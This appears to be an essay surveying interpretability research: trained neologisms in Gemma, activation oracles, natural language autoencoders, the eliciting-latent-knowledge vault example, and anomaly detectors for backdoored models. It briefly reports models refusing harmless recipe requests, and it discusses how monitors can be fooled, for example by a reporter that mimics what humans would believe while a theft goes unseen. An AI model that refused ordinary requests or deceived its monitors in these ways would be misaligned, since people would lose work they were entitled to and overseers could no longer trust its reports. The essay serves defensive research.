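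In a position paper, Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. They argue that a good new word is neither too detailed nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, and "thing" is so broad that it conveys almost no information. The concept also has to be within the learner's reach, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not yet alone. Finally, the word should combine with other words, so that people can ask for more or less of the concept, or for a version with one part changed.

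Their experiments teach such words to a language model, Google's Gemma. A model stores an embedding for every token and looks it up whenever the token appears in a prompt. The researchers add one token, w, with an embedding E_w that starts as random numbers or as a copy of some existing word's embedding. They write instructions that contain w, such as "Give me a w answer". They pair each instruction x with a response to encourage, y_c, and one to discourage, y_r. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves numbers in the direction that reduces an error, then changes E_w and nothing else:

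$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

The loss L falls as the model gives y_c a higher probability, both compared with y_r and compared with the original model. In a toy version that uses only the encouraged response, suppose a frozen model gives a short answer with probability p = σ(e₁ − 2e₂), where (e₁, e₂) is the new embedding and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. At (0, 0) the probability is 50%. One step of gradient descent on −ln p, with a step size of 1, moves the embedding to (0.5, −1), which raises the probability to σ(2.5), or about 92%. The model's weights, 1 and −2, have not changed, so a prompt without the new word gets exactly the answer the original model would have given.

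In the first experiment, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 words or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma's answers to the test questions never met these limits when the requests used "ensure", but many more did with the new word.

The second word was meant to produce variety. The researchers showed a stronger model up to four of its answers to a question and asked for another. Training encouraged the new answer and discouraged the one before it. The researchers also asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds a chosen number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. Adding the new word to the prompt raised that chance sharply.

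Unlike the first two words, which conveyed human ideas to Gemma, the third was meant to convey Gemma's idea of a good answer to people. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this kind of good, Gemma refused on the grounds that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the answers Gemma scored lowest, so the word had brought out part of what Gemma scores as bad. Over 50 answers of each kind, though, Gemma's average score was only modestly higher for the "extremely good" answers (3.8 out of 5) than for the "extremely not good" ones (3.2).

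### Asking the model what the word means

A model that has learned a new word can also answer questions about it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a new word in Gemma 3 4B for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples per concept. They then asked the model for synonyms of each word and gave it a questionnaire about the answers that word describes. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a longer description.

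A model may invent a definition, so the researchers tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the new word. The scores below show how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples each wording closed. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the examples.

| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
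| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The one-sentence concept has an ordinary name, which makes it useful for comparing the forms of description. We can describe it by example, with a set of answers that average 1.2 sentences, compared with Gemma's usual 42.9. We can also describe it by the formula "number of sentences = 1", which a program can check, or by comparison, as a stricter version of "short", another of the seven concepts. Finally, we can describe it by effect, as whatever shortens answers in the way the next table shows. The averages are calculated from the published percentages.

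| Added to the question | Average number of sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 |
| The new word | 2 |
| The longer description | 2 |
| "statement" | 7 |
| "text" | 18 |
| "declaration" | 22 |
| "record" | 43 |

A person could guess why "statement" works. But in an earlier, informal run, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for its new word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its answers to 15.8 sentences on average, and one tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The word "record" had no effect, so an odd request doesn't shorten answers by itself.

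Some synonyms probably reflect the training more than the concept. The embedding for "short" started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and the model gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which had almost no effect. A researcher could repeat the training from other starting words and discard the synonyms that change with the starting word.

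A description can also produce the right effect without being accurate. The training examples for "wrong answers" were deliberately incorrect, but the longer description asked for a random word or a string of characters, with no complete sentences. It still closed 127% of the gap because the score measured how wrong the answers were, and gibberish counts as wrong.

The follow-up included one concept closer to an unnamed feature. It counted an answer as "likely" if Gemini gave it a higher average probability than a reference answer, a property people cannot see. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt and 67% of the time with a trained word. Combining words was harder. When asked for an answer that was short, full of numbers and likely, Gemma had a combined score of 0.48 with trained words and 0.39 with examples.

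### Models that read activations

A new word works in prompts, but a researcher can't use it to find out what a given activation contains. To do that, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA in 2024, in which a language model answers questions about another model's activations, given as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a wider mix of tasks. The researcher runs the model under study on some text and records its activations. The researcher then gives a copy of that model a question containing placeholder tokens, and adds the recorded activations at those tokens after the copy's second layer. The copy learns to answer through further training on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions that the first model had received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text or predicts the words just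 before or after those where the activations were recorded.

The hardest test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The oracle had never been trained on activations from models altered in this way.

The answers are hard to trust, however. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an activation oracle's answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is, and cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activation and answer as any reader of that text could. Its answers would then reveal nothing about how the model being studied used the information.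 Researchers at Anthropic found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had answered as it did about getting past electronic locks, the oracle made up an explanation about users choosing memorable brand names.

### Descriptions that a second model turns back into activations

Question-answering needs training data with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a few short passages of text, and the reconstructor, which sees only the text, tries to recover h. Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

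$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))\rVert^2$$

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in English prose, whereas a sparse autoencoder represents them as a list of active latents. The NLA's verbalizer (AV) writes the description, and its reconstructor (AR) rebuilds the activation from that text. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

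This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, and some early versions drifted into garbled text that still reconstructed well. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude wrote, and they penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions don't seem to contain a private code.

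Researchers can check a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and in about half of the attempts it ended with "mouse" or "house" instead.

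Descriptions also led researchers to a problem in training data that they could confirm independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions included references to that language long before the model used it, as if the user were a foreign speaker. The researchers then searched for and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

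But NLAs make false claims at a substantial rate, which did not fall during training. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and confirm anything important by another method. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends grading claims in the same way when working with sparse autoencoders.

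Šekrst and Geld argue that the trouble lies in measuring success by reconstruction, because a description can identify an activation without being true. They imagine a description whose first half lists apologetic words that make the state active and whose second half claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the reconstruction score. The rabbit edit doesn't remove this difficulty, because the evidence there came from what the model wrote next and not from the reconstruction score. Anthropic's researchers did find that deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text, not claims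 about what the model was doing with it.

The newest results support part of this criticism. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One test checked whether the descriptions mentioned a technique that could have produced the model's answer to a maths problem, and another checked whether they revealed when a book was written. Scores on both rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase of training, in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, reduced the errors. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. The judge could also check claims only against the text, so it did not directly reward or penalise claims about the model's reasoning.

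NLAs can still reveal information that a model fails to report. Qwen3-8B guessed the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did from either source.

All these properties have names, and so do the secret words in the oracle test. Researchers could score the answers only because they knew those words. Nobody has shown that a trained reader can describe a feature that people lack words for. A verbalizer can use only existing words, and it learned to describe activations from summaries of the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information may be stored in a form that a model cannot put into words, and that NLAs don't reveal the geometry of a representation.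 For example, an NLA might write "near the end of a long line", but it would not reveal the curve.

### Does a new word only name the ignorance?

A new word for an unfamiliar feature could be as empty as "dormitive virtue", the phrase Molière mocked doctors for using to explain why opium puts people to sleep. Hewitt and colleagues concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, but they argue that a word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful, such as a request that the model then carries out. Suppose Gemma's standard for a good answer matched ours except that it favored longer answers. With a word for that standard, people could ask for short answers that meet it, and then check whether they got them.

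The history of science offers some support for this. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909, more than forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. The word was useful in the meantime because biologists could use it to predict which traits would appear in the next generation. No one could use "dormitive virtue" to predict anything beyond the sleepiness it was meant to explain.

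The trained words meet half of that standard. They control a model's answers, sometimes in combination, but the published experiments taught them only to models. Nobody has yet checked whether people who study such a word's outputs can tell which new answers belong under it. The word also may not match a concept the model already had, because training optimizes the embedding only to produce the desired answers. The follow-up study found that embeddings could grow unusually large, which made the researchers worry about how they would behave in general.

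A stronger test would start from a latent that nobody can label. The researchers could strengthen it while the model writes, train a new word on the contrast between those answers and the model's normal ones, and ask people to learn the word from examples. If those people could pick out new passages on which the original latent is active, the word would describe a feature of the network, not just a way of prompting it. This would only work for features that affect the model's writing. People would have to learn about a detector deep in an image classifier another way, such as from photographs that include near misses.

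## Can a model be checked when some of its concepts are not ours?

Teaching people to recognise a single unnamed feature takes several experiments, and an autoencoder can have millions of latents. Developers will therefore have to decide whether a model is safe while most of its features lack a tested description. Overseers ask about things they have words for, so a model could act on an unnamed feature that nobody thought to ask about. It could also divide up the world so differently that nothing inside it clearly matches what an ordinary question asks about.

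### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to explain the second difficulty. An AI system guards a diamond by operating the vault's machinery. Its predictor, a neural network, takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many series of actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might end with the diamond gone but still visible on the screen. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the theft in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a truthful account of such information.

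People could add a second output, the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator would answer based on what the predictor represents, while a human simulator would answer based on what a person watching the footage would believe.

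| Case | Diamond in the vault? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a theft on camera | No | No | No |
| Later: a theft the footage does not show | No | No | Yes |

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If the footage fooled people in 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect translator would fail to match 10 labels, while a perfect simulator would match them all, so training would favour the simulator.

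Translation depends on the predictor's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to represent the world. A person might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The predictor might record what is at every point in space. The translator could then search the points for a diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. This would be much harder if the predictor's concepts had no simple connection to objects. Christiano and colleagues call the search for the right correspondence between its concepts and ours "ontology identification". In 2021, they thought it possible that large language models already did some of their thinking in "quite alien" ways that had no short explanation.

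### Why more labels do not separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues tried to collect labels that a human simulator would get wrong. In one plan, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to mislead other people, and then labels what really happened, including things an observer would miss. But a reporter could still match these labels by imitating an ideal observer who considers everything a person could have thought of.

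AI assistants could then teach people more about the world, so that the labels reflect better knowledge. But training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to people, so within a realistic budget the predictor may use knowledge that the labellers still lack. A third plan would have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the footage best, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so they could no longer label the cases.

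In the first two plans, the labels come from some state of human understanding, so a reporter that simulates that understanding will fit them. The two reporters differ only on cases that the labellers can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered training that favours simpler or faster reporters. The simulator should be more complicated than the translator because it needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, while the simulator stays about the same size, so with a large enough predictor, training could favour the simulator instead. They found counterexamples to each version they examined in detail, but thought limits on computation were more promising than the rest.

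These are worst-case arguments, so a counterexample only has to be possible. Nobody has shown that real networks' concepts differ this much from ours. Language models seem to learn many common human concepts, probably including "diamond". The arguments are more worrying for networks that learn mainly from measurements, or for plans that depend on facts people don't know.

Later experiments have tested simpler versions of the problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and follow a faulty rule when it mentions "Bob". Researchers can use them to test whether a method trained on easy questions still works on hard ones. But the questions cover arithmetic, capital cities and similar topics, so they don't test whether a method can translate concepts that humans lack. The activation oracles described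 in the previous section are also a kind of reporter. An oracle that reconstructs the text and answers as any reader would behaves much like a human simulator.

### A detector without a description

Some checks on a model don't require knowing what its features represent. For example, a direction in the activations can serve as an alarm if it is reliably stronger before a known bad outcome.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on harmful intent, meaning requests for help with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to the chat model Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put an alarming text into capital letters. One detector, a linear probe on the model's activations, had an area under the curve of 0.999.

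Detectors built from sparse autoencoder latents did worse than the probe. No single latent could fit the training prompts. About 20 latents together fitted them, but this detector did noticeably worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the latent detectors to do better than the probe, because a detector limited to a few meaningful latents should have less room to learn coincidences. A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the originals.

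The result doesn't show why the latents fell short. The autoencoder may have missed the concept, or the model may have no compact concept of harmful intent and the probe may combine many other concepts. If the second explanation is right, the best detector is an unnamed mixture, and "harmful intent" is only the name of the labels used to train it. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

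The latents had one clear use, which was to expose a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, so readable latents helped make the unreadable probe trustworthy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well.

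This kind of detector needs examples of the bad outcome. It learns from people's judgement of which examples are bad, so it may miss harm that those people would not have recognised.

### Flagging what trusted inputs never show

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, needs no examples of failure. Researchers collect trusted inputs on which they believe the model works normally, measure its internal activity on them, and flag new inputs that produce different activity. One simple score, which can be computed without knowing what any latent represents, counts the autoencoder latents that are active on the new input but were never active on a trusted one. If trusted inputs activate only latents 1, 2, 5 and 9, an input that activates 1, 2, 7 and 11 scores 2.

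In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried this score and many others. Their quirky models used two groups of names in place of Alice and Bob. The detectors were given only easy questions with names from the Alice group, and then had to detect the faulty rule on hard questions with new names. The table gives the average area under the curve across detectors.

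| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were perfect on addition, but no detector worked for every task and model. Some of the successes may have been trivial. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test with only two names, probably because detectors could respond to the name itself.

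Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't compare activations at all. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the computation, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is its average correlation with n trusted inputs z₁, …, zₙ:

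$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

Here w is the altered weights, ℓ is the loss, and ŷ is the original model's answer to x, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. Suppose the loss on a trusted input changes by +1, −1, +2 and −2 across four altered copies of the model. An input whose loss changes by +2, −2, +3 and −3 has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted input, but one whose loss changes by +1, +1, −1 and −1 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous.

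The method was tested on language models with a planted backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the answer when a trigger appears. In one test, the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer. The method's area under the curve was 0.98, against 0.45 to 0.76 for four detectors that used activations. It was also at least 0.98 on the other planted backdoors. Evidence beyond backdoors is preliminary, and the method takes more computation than comparing activations.

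Detectors with scores this high can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them anomalous, and its detector flags 5% of normal requests. Even if the detector catches all 100, it will also flag about 50,000 normal requests, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. Requiring a second detector with the same threshold and independent errors to agree would cut the false alarms to about 2,500, or one real alarm in 26. But Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so their errors may not be independent. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based detector that takes little compute, then using their own detector to confirm its alarms.

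An anomaly can also be harmless. For example, an ordinary request in a language missing from the trusted set could activate new latents. Conversely, the detector treats an undesirable feature as normal if the model already relies on it when processing trusted inputs. The trusted set therefore has to contain cases where people trust both the model's answer and how the model reached it.

### What is new after training

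Developers can also compare a model before and after a round of training and investigate only the differences. A crosscoder can learn one set of latents for both models, giving each latent a separate direction in each model. If a latent's direction has length 0.9 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, the new model's share is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. A latent whose directions are equally long has a share of 50%. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to look for side effects of further training, or of attempts to make a model forget something.

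Further training often changes a model only slightly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites research indicating that it mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to find the subtle changes left by training on a narrow task. A list of new latents would also leave out changes in how the model uses old features, which may matter more than new features.

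The best recent evidence about false alarms comes from comparing unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some latents for each model so that the crosscoder would not force everything into shared ones. In OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent for refusing requests on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright and refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

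Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, reserving latents found more of the true differences but usually also produced more false ones. Some of the real findings also varied between training runs of the crosscoder. A broad latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in every run, but narrower political latents appeared in only some. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, followed by other tests.

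### Removing a feature and watching

Ablation can test a feature's effect without a label. Anthropic's researchers did this when they removed the J-space and found which tasks the model did worse on. If an ablation changes nothing, the researchers may have tried the wrong prompts. If a feature affects one prompt in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random prompts has about a 10% chance of including any that the feature affects, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 prompts. Testing on prompts where the feature is active is more efficient, but it still misses situations that aren't in the researchers' collection.

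### Two mistakes to avoid

It is a mistake to treat an unlabelled feature as harmless, and screening procedures can build this mistake in. Jiralerspong and Bricken used automated labels to pick out potentially concerning latents before testing what those latents did. An unlabelled latent with a harmful effect could have been excluded at the first step. Ranking latents by their effect on behaviour before reading any labels would avoid this, but would require more experiments.

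The opposite mistake is to treat a plausible label as proof. In the same study, strengthening a latent with the general label "OpenAI" made the model claim to be ChatGPT, which the label did not predict. Strengthening some other latents with readable labels, including one in Qwen3-8B related to the Falun Gong religious movement, had no consistent effect. The model's written reasoning can't replace a test of what a feature does, since its wording can drift when training rewards only the answer.

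### Full translation or partial understanding

Some researchers think that checking a very capable model will require translating what it represents into human concepts. Christiano and colleagues want a method that still works when people cannot judge a model's plans and neither past failures nor trusted inputs are a reliable guide. This would require a reporter that truthfully answers questions about what the model represents, even in cases nobody can label, and some way to recognise a correct translation. They hope the correct translation might be obvious to people once someone found it.

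Even this goal covers only clear questions about things people care about, such as whether the diamond is in the room, so it doesn't require a label for every feature. If the truthful answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work. A network full of unnamed features could pass such a check if a few human concepts were translated reliably.

Smith and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of concepts, and think an approximate understanding could be enough to debug a failure or to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They judge a tool by whether it outperforms simple alternatives on a task that matters. Relying on partial understanding would require realistic examples of failure or a reliable set of trusted examples, detectors that don't all fail together, and enough people to investigate the alarms.

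The choice depends partly on whether developers can collect failures as they occur and improve the detector, or must catch the failure the first time, a distinction drawn by Johnston and colleagues. They think current methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. For known, repeated problems such as harmful requests, partial understanding already gives useful detectors. There is much less evidence that detectors can catch a first failure involving an unfamiliar concept, because the researchers designed the faulty rules and backdoors in these experiments themselves and could describe each of them in a sentence.

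## Could a network have concepts that no human can understand?

The researchers who planted those faulty rules understood them from the start. Whether a trained network could learn something that no human can understand is partly a philosophical question, since nobody could produce an example and explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the hope that this doesn't happen as two conjectures. Their strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the system belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". Their weak principle is that people can understand most of it. They don't argue for either conjecture or define the class. But they think interpretability research depends on the weak principle, and that a good argument against it should make researchers consider other work.

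"Most" has to be measured somehow, and one suggested measure is variance explained. That could mislead, because the J-space in Anthropic's models accounts for less than a tenth of the variance but has a large effect on reasoning.

"No human can understand it" can also mean several things. It may mean that no one could grasp the concept unaided, which is common and harmless. For example, few people could add two numbers in their heads with the five waves that the modular addition network uses, but the method is easy to follow on paper. It may mean that no one could grasp the concept even with notes, tools and plenty of time, which is impossible if the strong principle is true. Or it may mean that no translation exists. This is never literally true of a digital network, because every feature is the result of a finite calculation that someone could write out in full, but there may be no translation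 that a person could use.

### Does universality extend to understanding?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare their conjecture to a view they find in the physicist David Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory, so a laptop can do whatever a supercomputer does, but more slowly. In the same way, some minds might be universal explainers, able to understand any other mind in their class. If people are universal explainers, a network in that class could be faster than us but would have no concepts that we could never understand.

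The part about computing does apply to people, because anyone with pencil and paper can carry out each step of a network's calculation. If one answer takes 100 million multiplications and each takes ten seconds, the work would last about 32 years without a break. However, someone who calculated AlphaGo's 37th move this way would know which move to play but not why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat understanding as a special kind of compression, and point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. Universal explanation therefore needs a separate argument that people can turn any such calculation into a form they can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave that argument to future work.

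### Finite but too long to use

The limits of human memory and attention are one reason to think a network could have concepts that no human can understand. Suppose a feature depends on 30 familiar yes-or-no properties, which can occur in about 1.07 billion combinations. If the rule for which combinations activate the feature followed no pattern, stating it would take a list of 1.07 billion entries. Each entry would be in ordinary words, but reading the list at one entry per second would take 34 years.

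A modest network can't store a rule that arbitrary, because a million 16-bit weights hold only 16 million bits and the table needs more than a billion. A network that gets nearly all the combinations right must therefore have found some regularity that allows a shorter description. But that description could still be 16 million bits long, which is about two million characters of text, or four novels, and every line might matter. So a network that generalises must have compressed its data, though the result may still be too long for a person to understand.

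People understand long descriptions by dividing them into parts. If the 30 properties fall into ten groups of three, and each group contributes a yes or no, a reader needs only ten tables of eight entries and a rule for combining the answers. Engineers understand aeroplanes this way even if no one knows every component. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a network's computation divides into parts that have little effect on one another, and the answer may differ between networks.

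Another argument for pessimism is that a dog can never learn what a prime number is, and people might be in a similar position with some networks. This shows that a mind can have fixed limits, but people have writing, mathematical notation and instruments, which dogs lack. People can't see the extra colours that some birds see, but they can measure the light from the birds' feathers and study how other birds respond. Buckner doubts that evolution prepared our minds for subjects such as protein folding, but he also cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that mature sciences outgrow our inborn sense of which things are alike.

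People can lack a concept for reasons other than the brain's limits. Freiesleben suggests that people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts for hunting that we no longer understand. We may lack their way of life rather than the ability to learn those concepts.

### Could we recognise concepts we can't translate?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Davidson (1973) asked whether it makes sense to suppose that others organise the world with wholly different concepts. He linked conceptual schemes to languages, so people with different schemes would have languages that can't be translated into each other. We would then need a reason to call something a scheme without translating it. One possible reason is that its sentences fit the evidence, which for Davidson amounts to saying that they are true. A different scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable".

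Davidson argues that we can't understand what "true" means for sentences in another language without translating them. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true, an English speaker has to say that it is true when snow is white, which translates it. If we can't translate a set of sentences, we have no grounds for calling them largely true, and so no grounds for calling them a conceptual scheme.

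Relying on an interpreter doesn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and a Saturnian offers to translate Plutonian for us. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating, since we might have misunderstood the offer. Researchers have a similar problem when they use one language model to describe another network's activations, so they need to check the descriptions by intervening on the network.

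Davidson's argument is about whole conceptual schemes. He accepts that a language may have a predicate (a term such as "is green" that applies to some things and not others) with no equivalent in ours, because the two languages otherwise have enough in common for us to notice the gap. An unnamed feature in a chess network is a local gap of this kind, since we share the board, the rules and many concepts with the network. His argument therefore doesn't rule out individual alien concepts.

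Davidson's argument doesn't support optimism either, because he concludes both that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts and that we can't meaningfully claim that everyone shares the same ones. To conclude that alien schemes are impossible, we would also have to assume that a difference nobody could recognise is not a difference. *In defence of a Dogma*, a 2004 reply in *Ratio*, argues that his step from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes" depends on an equivocation, the use of one term in two senses.

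Researchers also have evidence that an interpreter of speech lacks, because they can change the network and observe the effects. If the same direction reappears after retraining and has a consistent effect on the output, they have reason to think the network uses some property, even if they can't translate it. A follower of Davidson could reply that the researchers have found a cause but not yet a concept. The tests for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapted support this reply, because they require that the network can be wrong about whether an input has the property, and to judge that it is wrong, someone has to know at least roughly what the property is.

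### Meanings unlike ours

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) think an AI system could have "content" (what a word or an internal state means) that we lack. They give two replies to the view that translation must always succeed. First, we might recognise a system's activity as intelligent sorting and still find that none of our categories sort things the same way. Second, translation involves looking for beliefs, desires or rational action, and an AI system may have none of these even if its outputs have content.

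Their main example is a system that investigates why people in a community are dying younger. It searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic, and picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor these have in common might not fit any of our categories, such as "disease" or "violence". We would at least know that it is a property things have or lack, so we might learn it from examples or find a similar concept of our own. A map-making system that could invent its own methods would be harder to understand. Its maps might mix distance, time and politics, and we might not recognise them as maps.

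These examples are meant to show only that alien content is possible. Cappelen and Dever also imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is telling him it's snowing, because that is what the position of its quartz crystals means. They reply that not every pattern can have meaning, and that whoever proposes an unfamiliar source of meaning has to explain why it is one. Anyone who thinks a latent represents an alien concept needs to give the same kind of explanation.

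Cappelen and Dever also don't think that alien content would make communication hopeless. A description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting shows but still conveys part of it. We could also coin a word, say "gloobish", for "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever object that this word gives us no more access to the feature than pointing at the light would. "Gloobish" would be more useful if it meant the feature itself, but to give it that meaning we need to know what gives the system's outputs their meaning. Gemma's trained word for a good answer has this problem as long as people understand it only as "whatever Gemma scores highly".

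### Features that come from the processing

Some features may be artefacts rather than human concepts, alien concepts or errors. Buckner objects to sorting the patterns a network uses into only signal and noise, because this leaves out artefacts. His simplest example is the lens flare that a bright light causes in a photo. The flare helps us work out where the light is and how strong it is, but it isn't part of the scene.

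Another of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when we build a signal out of smooth waves. To imitate a signal that jumps between −1 and +1, we can add up these waves:

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x + \frac{\sin 3x}{3} + \frac{\sin 5x}{5} + \dots\right)$$

The sum overshoots next to each jump. It peaks at 1.27 with one wave and 1.20 with two, and however many we add, the peak never falls below about 1.18. Adding waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, even though the signal itself never rises above 1.

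People understand lens flares and the Gibbs phenomenon well, so an artefact needn't be mysterious. But someone who looked for a lens flare in the scene photographed would never find it, and might decide that it stood for something beyond human understanding. Similarly, researchers may fail to translate a feature because they are looking for its meaning in the world instead of in the network's processing. Image generators, for example, used to produce faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to the way the networks enlarged images, and reduced them by changing the method.

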